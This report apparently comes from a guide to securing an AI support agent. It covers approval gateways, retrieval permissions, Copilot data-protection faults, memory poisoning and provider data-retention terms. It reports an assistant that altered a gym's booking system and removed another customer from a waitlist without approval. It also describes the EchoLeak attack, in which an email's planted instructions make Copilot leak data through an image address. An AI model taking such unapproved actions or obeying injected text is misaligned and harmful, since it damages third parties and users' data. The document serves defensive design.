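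Software outside the model should decide when to ask for approval. ASD (2026), the Australian cyber agency, describes a case that ABC News reported on 10 August. An AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. This helped fulfil its user's request, but the user had not explicitly approved it and the assistant could not reverse it.

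ASD recommends that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users. If the assistant had been left to decide when to ask for approval, it might have treated removing the other customer as an ordinary part of booking a class. An attacker who manipulates an agent can also tell it not to ask. A gateway that held every change to another person's booking for approval would have stopped the assistant whatever it concluded. The user might still have approved the removal, so the gym's booking system should also prevent one customer from changing another's place.

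A reviewer needs more than the name of a tool, and OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. In the broken glasses example, the screen might show a £12 refund to customer 18213 for order 5521, the £30 the customer paid, any earlier refunds and the photograph. The gateway should build this summary from the actual request and the shop's records, because a manipulated model could describe a £1,200 refund as a £12 one. If the agent changes the amount after approval, it needs a new approval.

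### Habitual approval

People who see many approval requests often stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But many users had also set rules that reduced the number of prompts. About 43% of active command-line users let a programming language such as Python run without asking, which in practice permits almost anything, and another 5% allowed every shell command.

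Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what behavior it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People might be more careful with their own code than in a test environment, but it is hard to believe that this accounts for all the failures to refuse.

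Anthropic's automatic, model-based reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the reviewer the default. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately tested the reviewer on examples designed to deceive it. The reviewer missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

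The support agent could easily produce the same habit in the shop's staff. If it answered 500 emails a day and two employees had to approve every reply, each would have to review one roughly every two minutes for eight hours. Staff should therefore see only refunds and the few replies that the gateway holds for a specific reason. Claude Code users were more willing to reject plans than individual permission requests (39% compared with 3%), although they may have rejected many plans because they disliked the approach.

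### Caps, delays and undo

A spending cap limits losses without someone having to review every payment. The refund tool could pay up to £20 without approval, but never more than the customer paid for the order. An attacker could still submit many small claims, so the tool also needs a daily limit across all customers, such as £200. A person must approve any refund that would exceed the £20 or £200 limit. OpenAI recommends building such limits into the payment action so they apply however the request arrives.

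A delay gives staff time to notice a mistake. The shop could pay small refunds at ten the next morning and let staff cancel them until then, but this works only if someone checks the list of pending refunds. Delays suit some actions better than others, because the agent may have to continue its task while an action is held. On open-ended tasks under attack, agents that had to continue past one action held by KAIROS kept 90% of their success rate, but those that had to continue past two or more kept only 62%. A refund is usually the last step in a ticket, so the agent can finish its other work while the payment waits.

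Undoing changes works well for files and database entries. Hempel and colleagues describe systems that save a snapshot before a risky command, and others that pair each tool with an action that reverses its effect. The shop can restore a deleted draft this way, but it can't make a customer's address private again once a stranger has read it. A refund may also be difficult to get back after the bank has paid it.

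## Controlling which company data the system can read

An address can't be made private again once it leaks, so it is safer if the agent never reads one it doesn't need. The token for order 5521 stops the support agent from reading other customers' orders, but it doesn't limit which details of that order the agent receives. It also doesn't cover the policies, contracts and old emails that companies keep outside their databases. AI systems usually access those through retrieval, a search that selects text for the model.

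### How retrieval works

Suppose the shop gives its eight employees an assistant that answers questions from the company's shared drive. A model can't read thousands of files for every question, so the software finds relevant passages first. This method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has four steps:

1. An indexing program opens each document and splits it into chunks of a few paragraphs.
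2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program stores the text and vectors in an index.
3. When an employee asks a question, the software turns it into a vector *q* and compares it with each chunk's vector *c*. A common measure is cosine similarity, *q*·*c* / (|*q*||*c*|), which is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way.
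4. The harness places the closest chunks, perhaps five, in the model's context (the text it receives) with the question, and the model writes an answer.

Permissions can be lost at several points. A file server checks a user's permissions whenever they open a file, but the indexing program usually runs under an account that can open everything. The index is then a second copy of the text that the file server doesn't protect. Unless the program also copies each file's access list, nothing in the index shows who may read a chunk. Even with those lists, a search run under a shared service account can't apply them, because the account doesn't identify the employee.

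The answer can also end up in a document that more people can open than the source. Microsoft has dealt with part of this problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for searching a company's email, files and chats. According to Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026), files that Copilot generates have, since July, inherited the highest sensitivity label (a tag such as "Confidential") found in the data it used.

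### Filtering before or after the search

The software can store access lists with the chunks and search only the chunks the employee may read. It can instead search everything and remove forbidden chunks before the model receives them. The organisation can also keep separate indexes for different groups. These methods behave differently when access rights change after indexing.

Suppose every employee can read a file of supplier prices when the shop indexes it as 12 chunks at 2 a.m. on Monday. At 2 p.m. the manager restricts the file to herself. At 3 p.m. a warehouse worker asks the assistant what the shop pays for wine glasses. The next index update is at 2 a.m. on Tuesday.

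| Method | Result at 3 p.m. on Monday | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search, using stored access lists | The worker gets the prices, because the chunks still carry the old list | The update must rewrite the list on all 12 chunks |
| Filter after the search, asking the file server for current rights | The software removes the chunks and the model never receives them | Nothing |
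| Separate indexes for staff and the manager | The worker gets the prices, because the chunks are still in the staff index | The update must move all 12 chunks |

Filtering after the search works here only because it checks current rights. If it used the stored lists, it would produce the same error as the earlier filter. Filtering at this stage can also make the answer worse. If four of the five closest chunks come from the restricted file, the model receives only one, even though the sixth-closest might have been useful.

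*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says filtering after the search is not enough on its own, because the index has already released the forbidden text and a single faulty filter could pass it to the model. It rates separate indexes as strong protection for the most sensitive material, but they require duplicate copies and their number can grow quickly, since three groups have seven possible combinations of readers and ten have 1,023. In its example, an insurance officer may see one claim but not the next, and the system uses stored lists, a second filter after them and a separate index for restricted documents. That combination also makes sense for the shop's staff assistant, provided the second filter checks permissions with the file server.

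The support agent needs much less data. Its index contains only the help pages that the shop publishes, so a customer can't extract anything confidential from it.

Letting a model decide who may see a document is a poor substitute for these filters. *ARBITER* (2025) tested the idea on invented roles and reached 85% accuracy, which the paper judged too low for deployment. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval, cites a confidentiality filter whose recall (the share of relevant cases it caught) fell to 74.35% when users didn't name the project they were asking about. Ordinary filters, however, depend on accurate access lists and labels. The survey found that some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong.

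### Oversharing

An assistant can expose a company's confidential data even when it respects every permission. Microsoft says Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view. But John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed in years. In the sketch that prompted the article, an employee asks for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February.

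The file would have been just as accessible before the company bought an assistant, but it was protected by how hard it was to find. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, whereas agents don't get tired. He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells protection against this, and he gave no figures, but Microsoft itself calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of organisations surveyed by CoreView, another vendor, had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears of exposing confidential data.

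The direct remedy is an access review. An administrator lists the files and sites that many people can open, and each owner confirms or removes that access. Company-wide sites, public links and old groups are the obvious places to start. The review also protects against employees who search by hand, but it can take months in a large company, and people keep sharing files in the meantime.

Excluding whole sources is quicker. Restricted Content Discovery, a Microsoft feature, hides chosen SharePoint sites (shared online document libraries) from Copilot, while people with access can still open them. A company could exclude its personnel, legal and acquisitions sites on the first day and restore some of them after a review. While a site is excluded, Copilot can't help with legitimate questions about it either.

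### Sensitivity labels

Administrators can use labels to exclude data more precisely, down to a single file or email. But a label's name doesn't block anything by itself. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) advises administrators to check what usage rights the label grants and whether a data loss prevention (DLP) rule acts on it. For example, a DLP rule can stop Copilot from processing any file labelled "Highly Confidential".

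Even a correct rule has gaps. Microsoft's documentation lists several:

- Copilot can still cite an excluded file, and a title such as "Closure of the Leeds office" may reveal enough.
- The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025.
- Employees can upload files for Copilot to analyse, but DLP can't scan the contents of those files.
- A change to the rule can take up to four hours to apply.

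Label rules also miss sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Microsoft plans a control for some of these files in Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, but Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives an estimated date of January 2027. The control would work only on files that an earlier scan had classified as sensitive.

In early 2026, a fault let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though administrators had correctly set up DLP rules prohibiting it. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. The NHS in the UK was among the organisations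 that flagged the fault internally. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026).

Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That is plausible, since the emails were the users' own, and it makes this a much smaller incident than a leak to outsiders. But companies had used the rule to keep certain text away from the AI altogether, and the rule failed for at least two weeks.

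Office365ITPros tested the repaired rule by sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot found the email but did not show its contents. Any company can run this test with little effort and repeat it after updates. The test should include a labelled message in every folder, because testing only the inbox would have missed the fault.

### EchoLeak

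Correct permissions and labels also don't stop an outsider from exploiting an employee's access to data. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found a way to do this in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft. They called it EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct an attack on Copilot. An outsider sends an employee an email whose instructions look like ordinary business requests. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, the system retrieves the email and places it in the model's context beside internal material. Copilot follows the email's instructions and adds an image to its answer, with sensitive details in the image's web address. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

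The EchoLeak attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams messages. Microsoft had filters against injected instructions, outside links and outside images, but the attack bypassed them all. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented it (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

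Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside the company directed the model to trusted data from inside it. The employee was allowed to read both the email and the files, so a permission filter would have let both through. Once both were in the same context, only the model and the filters around it could stop the email from influencing what the model did with the files.

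Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the researchers published it, and customers didn't have to do anything. Neither Microsoft nor Aim Labs knew of any real attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

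The repair did not fix the underlying problem. In June 2026, Underhill's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reported a Copilot flaw that needed one click. The three zero-click methods mentioned at the start, which Simonovich published in December in *ReLeak* (2026), again began with an email. Data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and Microsoft closed these routes between 17 September and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Blocking each new exit is necessary, but researchers have kept finding others.

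Keeping outside text away from internal data would deal with the cause. A copy of Microsoft's documentation hosted on Wombatech describes a preview setting that stops Copilot from using emails from external domains. A company whose staff mostly search internal reports could probably accept that restriction. The shop would lose most of the benefit of searching its email, because nearly all its emails come from customers.

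### Limiting rows and fields

The support agent has to combine a stranger's email with internal data, so the shop should give it as little of that data as possible. Databases can limit which rows (individual records) and fields (details within each record) a program receives.

The shop's database tool should connect through an account that can read only the rows for the customer named in the token, in case the tool's own check of each request fails. Row-level security enforces this limit by having the database add a condition, such as `customer_id = 18213`, to every query. If the tool forgets to filter by customer, the database then returns only that customer's orders instead of everyone's. The tool still tells the database which customer to use, so an error at that point could open the wrong customer's record.

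There is little measured evidence for row-level security. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites an experiment in which it reduced leaks between customers of a shared system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of only about two leaks, which could be due to chance. The better argument for row-level security is that the database applies the access condition whatever the model requests.

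For fields, the shop can create a view, a restricted version of a table that leaves out chosen columns. To handle the broken glasses, the agent needs surprisingly little:

| Field | Does the agent receive it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Yes | To address the customer |
| Order number, items and quantities | Yes | To identify the broken glasses |
| Price paid and discount | Yes | To calculate the refund |
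| Delivery status and date | Yes | To answer questions about late or damaged parcels |
| Earlier refunds on this order | Yes | To avoid refunding the same glasses twice |
| Email address, postal address and phone number | No | The gateway addresses the reply, and customers change their details on the website |
| Payment details and date of birth | No | No support task requires them |
| The customer's other orders | No | The ticket concerns one order |
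| Gift messages and staff notes | No | Free text could contain hidden instructions or private remarks |

With these limits, the request for a neighbour's phone number fails because the agent can't look up any phone number. An attacker can't use a gift message to plant a fraudulent payment link either. Some tickets will need more data, such as one about a parcel that went to an old address. The agent should pass those to an employee instead of getting access to more data for every ticket.

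### What agents remember

Many agents also save notes for later tasks, such as a user's preferences or a solution that worked. Suppose an employee once gives a customer a full refund for a damaged lamp and lets them keep it. If the AI support agent saves this as a general rule, it may offer the same to everyone.

An attacker can exploit memory deliberately. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the process with a short formula:

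**cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)**

Here *xₜ* is the request in session *t*, *Mₜ₋₁* is the memory left by the previous session, and ρ is the retrieval mechanism that selects the notes *cₜ* for the model's context. If the agent reads a malicious email in session 3 and saves part of it, the saved text becomes part of *M₃*. ρ may then retrieve that text in session 4 or session 40, after the email itself has left the context.

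An attacker can poison an agent's memory without access to the memory store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines attacks through ordinary tool inputs, which the agent routinely saves. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) got assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about their users, which could influence later conversations. Instructions to be careful gave inconsistent protection. Detectors that use a model's internal activity separated poisoned examples from clean ones well, but companies that use a model through an API usually can't access that activity.

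*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes freely improves agents' performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, so saving less would reduce both the benefit and the risk. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection don't fully cover memory attacks. One likely reason is that a saved note can lose its connection to the email it came from. The harness should therefore store the source with every note and treat notes from outside text as untrusted.

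An organisation can limit the damage in three other ways. Keeping separate memory for each user and task prevents one customer's email from affecting another customer's ticket. Setting expiry dates removes bad notes that nobody has noticed, although an attacker can send the email again. Having an employee review notes suits those that many users will share, since there are fewer of them and a mistake in one affects more people. Reviewers should see the source as well as the note, because a false refund rule can look sensible on its own.

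The support agent needs little memory. For each ticket, ordinary software records the order number, the refund and the current status, and deletes the record 90 days after the ticket closes. The agent can read that record only while working on that ticket, and it can't save its own notes. If staff want it to handle damaged lamps differently, they change the help page.

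## Setting terms for data sent to the provider

The support agent now receives few details about each customer, but all of those details go to the provider, along with everything the customer wrote. The harness resends the earlier text with each of its three calls to the model, so the provider receives the email about the broken glasses three times and the order record twice. The shop can't delete those copies itself, so it depends on the settings the provider offers and on the contract between them.

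### One prompt's path

| Step | What happens to the text | Condition the organisation can set | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | The harness sends it over an encrypted connection | Allow only the provider's address for a chosen region | Technical |
| Processing | The provider decrypts it and runs the model | Choose where this happens, if the provider offers a choice | Technical setting, backed by contract |
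| Caching | The provider saves intermediate results for reuse | Turn caching off or limit it to memory, if possible | Technical |
| Safety review | Software looks for misuse, and staff may read flagged text | Exclude or limit human review | Contractual |
| Storage | Logs and some features keep a copy | Agree zero data retention and avoid features that store data | Both |
| Deletion | The provider erases stored copies | Set a maximum period, and delete uploaded files after use | Both |
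| Disclosure | Subcontractors or a court may obtain the text | Require a list of subcontractors and notice of legal demands | Contractual |

The shop's own proxy can enforce the first condition. The provider's software applies the other technical settings, so the shop has to trust that it does so or get evidence from audits and attestation, which the next section covers.

Caching matters more for agents than for most software because an agent keeps resending the same opening text. The model calculates sets of numbers called key-value tensors as it reads that text, and caching saves them so the model doesn't have to repeat the work. OpenAI may keep encrypted tensors for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model, and lists this as a limitation of zero data retention. Google also deletes its cache within 24 hours, but on some models it moves cached data to disk when memory runs out, unless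 the customer turns this off. Anthropic holds its cache only in memory.

When a product adds a new model, its subcontractors can change, so an administrator who enables the model may also be approving a new company to handle the organisation's data. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself on Foundry, its platform for developers, and OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts. But Microsoft offers Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot with Anthropic as a subcontractor. In its guidance for a rollout due to finish in February 2026, Microsoft excluded those models from its commitment to keep European customers' data in the EU, and switched them off by default in the EU and UK. In July Microsoft added OpenAI as a subcontractor for models that OpenAI operates, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026).

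### Training and storage

Providers often say they don't train on business data, meaning they don't use it to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can still keep prompts in a log. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless customers opt in, but by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. During that time an intruder could steal the text or a court could demand it.

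Consumer accounts have weaker terms than business accounts. OpenAI may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but it trains on business customers' data only if they opt in. Anthropic keeps conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans, with no option for zero data retention. If a support worker pastes a complaint into a personal account, the shop's business agreement doesn't cover it.

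### Business terms compared

The main sources for these terms are OpenAI's API documentation as of 6 November 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* as of 4 December, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* as of 29 November. Google Cloud describes its abuse monitoring on a separate page, as of 23 November. Microsoft last revised its Foundry terms on 3 October 2025.

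| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google Agent Platform | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Only with permission or instruction | Only with permission or instruction |
| Default retention | Abuse logs up to 30 days; some features longer | 30 days for Fable and Mythos models; unclear for others | Up to 90 days for suspicious prompts to most Google models; 30 days for all text sent to "Advanced AI" models | A sample of text after signs of abuse; no stated period |
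| Human review | None under zero retention, except for suspected child abuse images | Approved staff may read flagged text from Fable and Mythos (June 2026) | Staff may read flagged prompts; customers with a master agreement are exempt for Google's own models | Staff may read flagged text, unless Microsoft approves an exemption |
| Zero retention | With approval | With approval; Fable and Mythos need a newer arrangement | Customer changes several settings; some models need approval | With approval for abuse logs; some features still store data |
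| Region | Ten for storage, three of them also for processing | US or global processing (May 2026) | Customer's choice; the global endpoint may use any region | Customer's choice for storage; "Global" deployments may process anywhere |
| Customer-held keys | Available for business products (undated) | Optional under the newer arrangement | Do not cover abuse logs or the disk cache | Optional for stored data, except in some previews |

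Anthropic says in its documentation that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. But it also calls 30 days "standard data retention" there and refers customers without a special arrangement to a separate policy. A customer should therefore ask which period applies to its account.

The terms for the same model can differ depending on where the organisation buys it. Anthropic handles the data that customers send through Anthropic's own API, but Amazon handles it when they use the models on Amazon Bedrock. A customer that OpenAI has approved for zero retention must apply for it again when using OpenAI's models through Google. Without that second approval, Google logs prompts to those models for 30 days. One Google page lists the United States as the location of these logs and another lists the customer's chosen region, so an organisation that needs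 European storage should get Google to confirm the location in writing.

Storage and processing can also happen in different places. OpenAI can store data in the UK but does not guarantee to process it there, while its European region covers both. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional service on models released since 5 March 2026. To choose any region other than the United States, a customer also needs OpenAI's approval for tighter retention controls, which a small organisation may find difficult to get.

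An organisation that holds its own encryption key can make stored copies of its data unreadable by withdrawing the key. Copies that the key doesn't cover, such as Google's abuse logs, remain readable. The key also can't hide a prompt from the provider, because the model needs readable text.

### Exceptions to zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them, with stated exceptions. Many of these exceptions are features that can't work without storage. OpenAI excludes uploaded files, stored conversations and batches of requests that run later. Anthropic also excludes files and batches, along with its code-execution tool, whose data it may keep for up to 30 days.

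Some exceptions are easy to trigger by accident. Anthropic's older web-search tool qualifies for zero retention, but versions from February 2026 onwards run code to filter the results, so they don't qualify unless the developer turns the filtering off. Anthropic doesn't normally block requests that use a feature that doesn't qualify, so a routine update could take data outside the agreement without producing an error. Customers under its separate arrangement for US health data have better protection, because the API rejects most features that the arrangement doesn't cover.

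Customers must find and change several settings to limit what Google stores. Its Interactions API stores conversations unless the developer sets `store` to false. Google also logs queries for up to three days when an answer uses Google Search, and logs prompts and outputs for 30 days when an answer uses Google Maps. Customers can't turn off this logging while using these features.

Safety and legal exceptions apply even if the organisation configures everything correctly. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material so that staff can review them. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a customer for certain models after giving written notice.

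Customers can confirm that Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring by checking that `ContentLogging` is false in their account settings. Automated checks continue, but Microsoft cautions that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review. Microsoft may also restrict customers whose requests suggest serious or repeated abuse.

### Retention for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its Mythos and Fable models, including for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. A system that discards each request after checking it can't detect this pattern.

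Many banks and other regulated companies found this hard to accept. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, leaves prompts and responses in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's software examines related requests together and reports only the type and severity of suspected misuse. OpenAI's staff can't read the text, even when the software flags it.

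Anthropic announced a similar system on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud account under their own keys, and their own staff investigate the alerts. By 4 December, eligible organisations could use Mythos and Fable under this arrangement.

Under both systems, "zero retention" means the provider keeps no copy. The customer has to keep one instead, pay to store it and protect it from intruders. A court could also demand it from the customer. A bank that already stores sensitive records may prefer this, but the shop would be creating a collection of its customers' emails that it doesn't otherwise need.

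### The New York Times case

In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted them as possible evidence. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison quotes. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. A company using the API without such an agreement could therefore have its prompts preserved even though OpenAI had promised not to train on them.

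OpenAI's duty to preserve new records ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the records it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts that the parties had agreed on.

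In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). The district court upheld the order on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI complied. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

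OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times originally demanded 1.4 billion conversations, and that Anthropic was willing to produce five million users' conversations in a different lawsuit. OpenAI is arguing its own side, but the two examples make it unwise to assume that only one provider faces such demands in court.

The preservation order didn't cover enterprise customers, but another court could decide differently. Customers with zero retention had firmer protection because OpenAI had none of their prompts stored. A contract can't override a court order, but it can require the provider to notify the customer where the law allows, so that the customer has a chance to object.

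### Duties under data-protection law

The shop remains responsible for its customers' data after sending it to the provider. Under UK and EU law, the shop is the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The provider is normally a processor, which handles the data on the shop's behalf.

The law requires a written contract between the controller and the processor. It must limit the processor to the controller's instructions, require it to protect the data, control its use of subcontractors and make it delete or return the data when the service ends. Large providers have standard versions, such as the data processing addendum described in OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The shop should check that its account includes one.

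Sending personal data abroad requires a further legal basis, such as an official decision that the destination protects data adequately or a set of approved contract clauses. This requirement can still apply when the data is stored in the UK, if the provider processes prompts in another country or lets staff there read them.

A controller must also carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes what happens to the data, why the organisation needs it, what could go wrong and how the organisation will reduce the risk. The ICO (2024), the UK's data-protection regulator, drafted one for its own use of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The draft covers only the new effects of turning on Copilot, but is 169 pages long including appendices. The shop's assessment can be much shorter, because its agent handles one kind of task and a fixed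 list of fields.

### Redaction before sending

The shop can also remove personal details before the text leaves its server. Redaction deletes them or covers them with a label. Pseudonymisation replaces them with stand-ins and keeps a table for reversing the change:

1. A program searches the email for details with a fixed form, such as phone numbers and postcodes.
2. A small language model marks names and other details that have no fixed form.
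3. The program replaces each detail with a stand-in such as `CUSTOMER_1`, and saves the pair in a table for that ticket.
4. The provider's model writes a reply to `CUSTOMER_1`, and the gateway puts the real name back.

Redaction software should run on the organisation's own machines, because an online service would receive the details it is meant to remove. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds names, bank account numbers and similar data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Organisations can download it and run it themselves.

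Even a filter with a low error rate can miss many personal details. Suppose the shop receives 500 emails a day with three personal details in each, and the filter catches 98% of them. It would miss about 30 details a day, and about 6% of emails (1 − 0.98³) would still contain at least one. Accuracy also varies with the text, as it did for the confidentiality filter in the previous section. The shop should therefore test a filter on past emails that staff have marked by hand. Even if the filter caught all 300 details in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 1%, using the usual 95% upper bound of 3/*n* for *n* details.

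Removing names doesn't make text anonymous. A customer might mention being the only vet in a small village, and a photograph of the broken glasses might include the address label on the parcel. In law, pseudonymised text also remains personal data for the shop, because the shop holds the table that links the pseudonyms to customers.

A filter that removes too much text makes the agent less useful. If a customer called Rose complains about rose-coloured glasses, a filter that replaces both words hides which product she means. Deleting dates would prevent the agent from working out whether a parcel was late. If a customer asks why a parcel went to one address instead of another, replacing both with `ADDRESS` prevents the agent from telling them apart, but numbered placeholders would keep them distinct.

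The shop can usefully search emails for phone numbers, card numbers and postcodes and remove them, because they have fixed forms and the agent never needs them. Replacing first names too would require a second model and do little more to hide who the customer is, since the rest of the email often reveals it.

### Running an open-weight model

An organisation can avoid sending prompts to a model provider by itself running an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for others to download. The prompts then don't reach a provider's logs, human reviewers or subcontractors, and a court can't demand them from the provider. A court can still demand the organisation's own logs, and if the model runs on rented servers, the cloud company remains a processor.

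An organisation that runs a model on capacity it manages takes over work that the provider used to do. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* explains that these customers are responsible for the infrastructure. Microsoft doesn't scan every model in its catalogue for security problems, and it advises customers to isolate these systems in a virtual network. The organisation also loses the provider's monitoring for misuse. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that fine-tuning, or further training, can remove a model's built-in safeguards.

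The choice of models is narrower too, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights and OpenAI doesn't publish those of its flagship GPT models. Cost depends on how busy the system is. At 500 emails a day, with three ten-second model calls per email, the shop's model would work for about four hours a day, and the shop would pay for an expensive server that sat idle for the other twenty.

Self-hosting suits an organisation that is not allowed to send certain data outside and already has staff to run the servers. The shop has eight employees and sends limited data, so a hosted model with strict terms is the better choice.

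### The support agent's data conditions

| Subject | Condition | How the shop applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The shop's business API account only | Technical: the proxy rejects other accounts |
| Training | No training on the shop's data | Contractual, with data-sharing options switched off |
| Retention | Zero retention if the provider approves it, otherwise no more than 30 days, apart from stated safety and legal exceptions | Contractual, with `store` set to false where the API has that option |
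| Features | No hosted files, code execution, web search or stored conversations | Technical: the proxy allows only ordinary model requests, and the harness requests no hosted tools |
| Model | Only models that meet the retention condition | Technical: the harness uses a fixed model name |
| Location | UK or EU storage if available, with a legal basis for any transfer | Setting and contract |
| Content | The approved order fields and the email, without phone numbers, card numbers or postcodes | Technical: the shop's server removes them |
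| Disclosure | A current list of subcontractors, and notice of legal demands where the law allows | Contractual |

The shop already runs refund scripts in its own sandbox, so it loses nothing by ruling out the provider's code execution. If the provider refuses zero retention, the shop can reasonably accept 30-day retention, since each prompt concerns one order and contains few personal details.

Someone also has to recheck these conditions at least every three months and before each change of model, because providers change them. Ansari found that Google's documentation, as saved on 22 May 2026, gave a 60-day retention period for logs from its "Advanced AI" models. By 23 November the period was 30 days. That change favoured customers, but a change Anthropic made in June did not.

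## Verifying the provider, the model and connected software

The shop can reread its provider's terms every three months, but those terms are only promises. Nobody from the shop can inspect the servers where the provider discards the text under zero data retention. The shop also depends on a model, a mail service and dozens of software packages made by others, and it can't see how most of them work.

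### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about a provider ranges from its own word to cryptographic proof. For a promise not to store prompts, it might take these forms, with the weakest first:

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's statement | A web page says that the provider doesn't store prompts | The page may be wrong, out of date or about another product |
| Contract | The provider makes the promise in writing and owes compensation if it breaks it | The shop may never find out about a breach |
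| Independent audit | An auditor checks the deletion settings and a sample of records | The audit covers a chosen system over a past period |
| Customer's own test | The shop sends a request with storage switched off, then tries to retrieve it | The provider could hold a copy that customers can't retrieve |
| Cryptographic proof | The server proves which software it is running before the shop sends any text | Someone still has to check that this software stores nothing |

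Stronger evidence usually covers less. A cryptographic proof applies only to particular software on a particular machine, so even if the shop could get one, it would also want a contract, which can cover everything the provider does.

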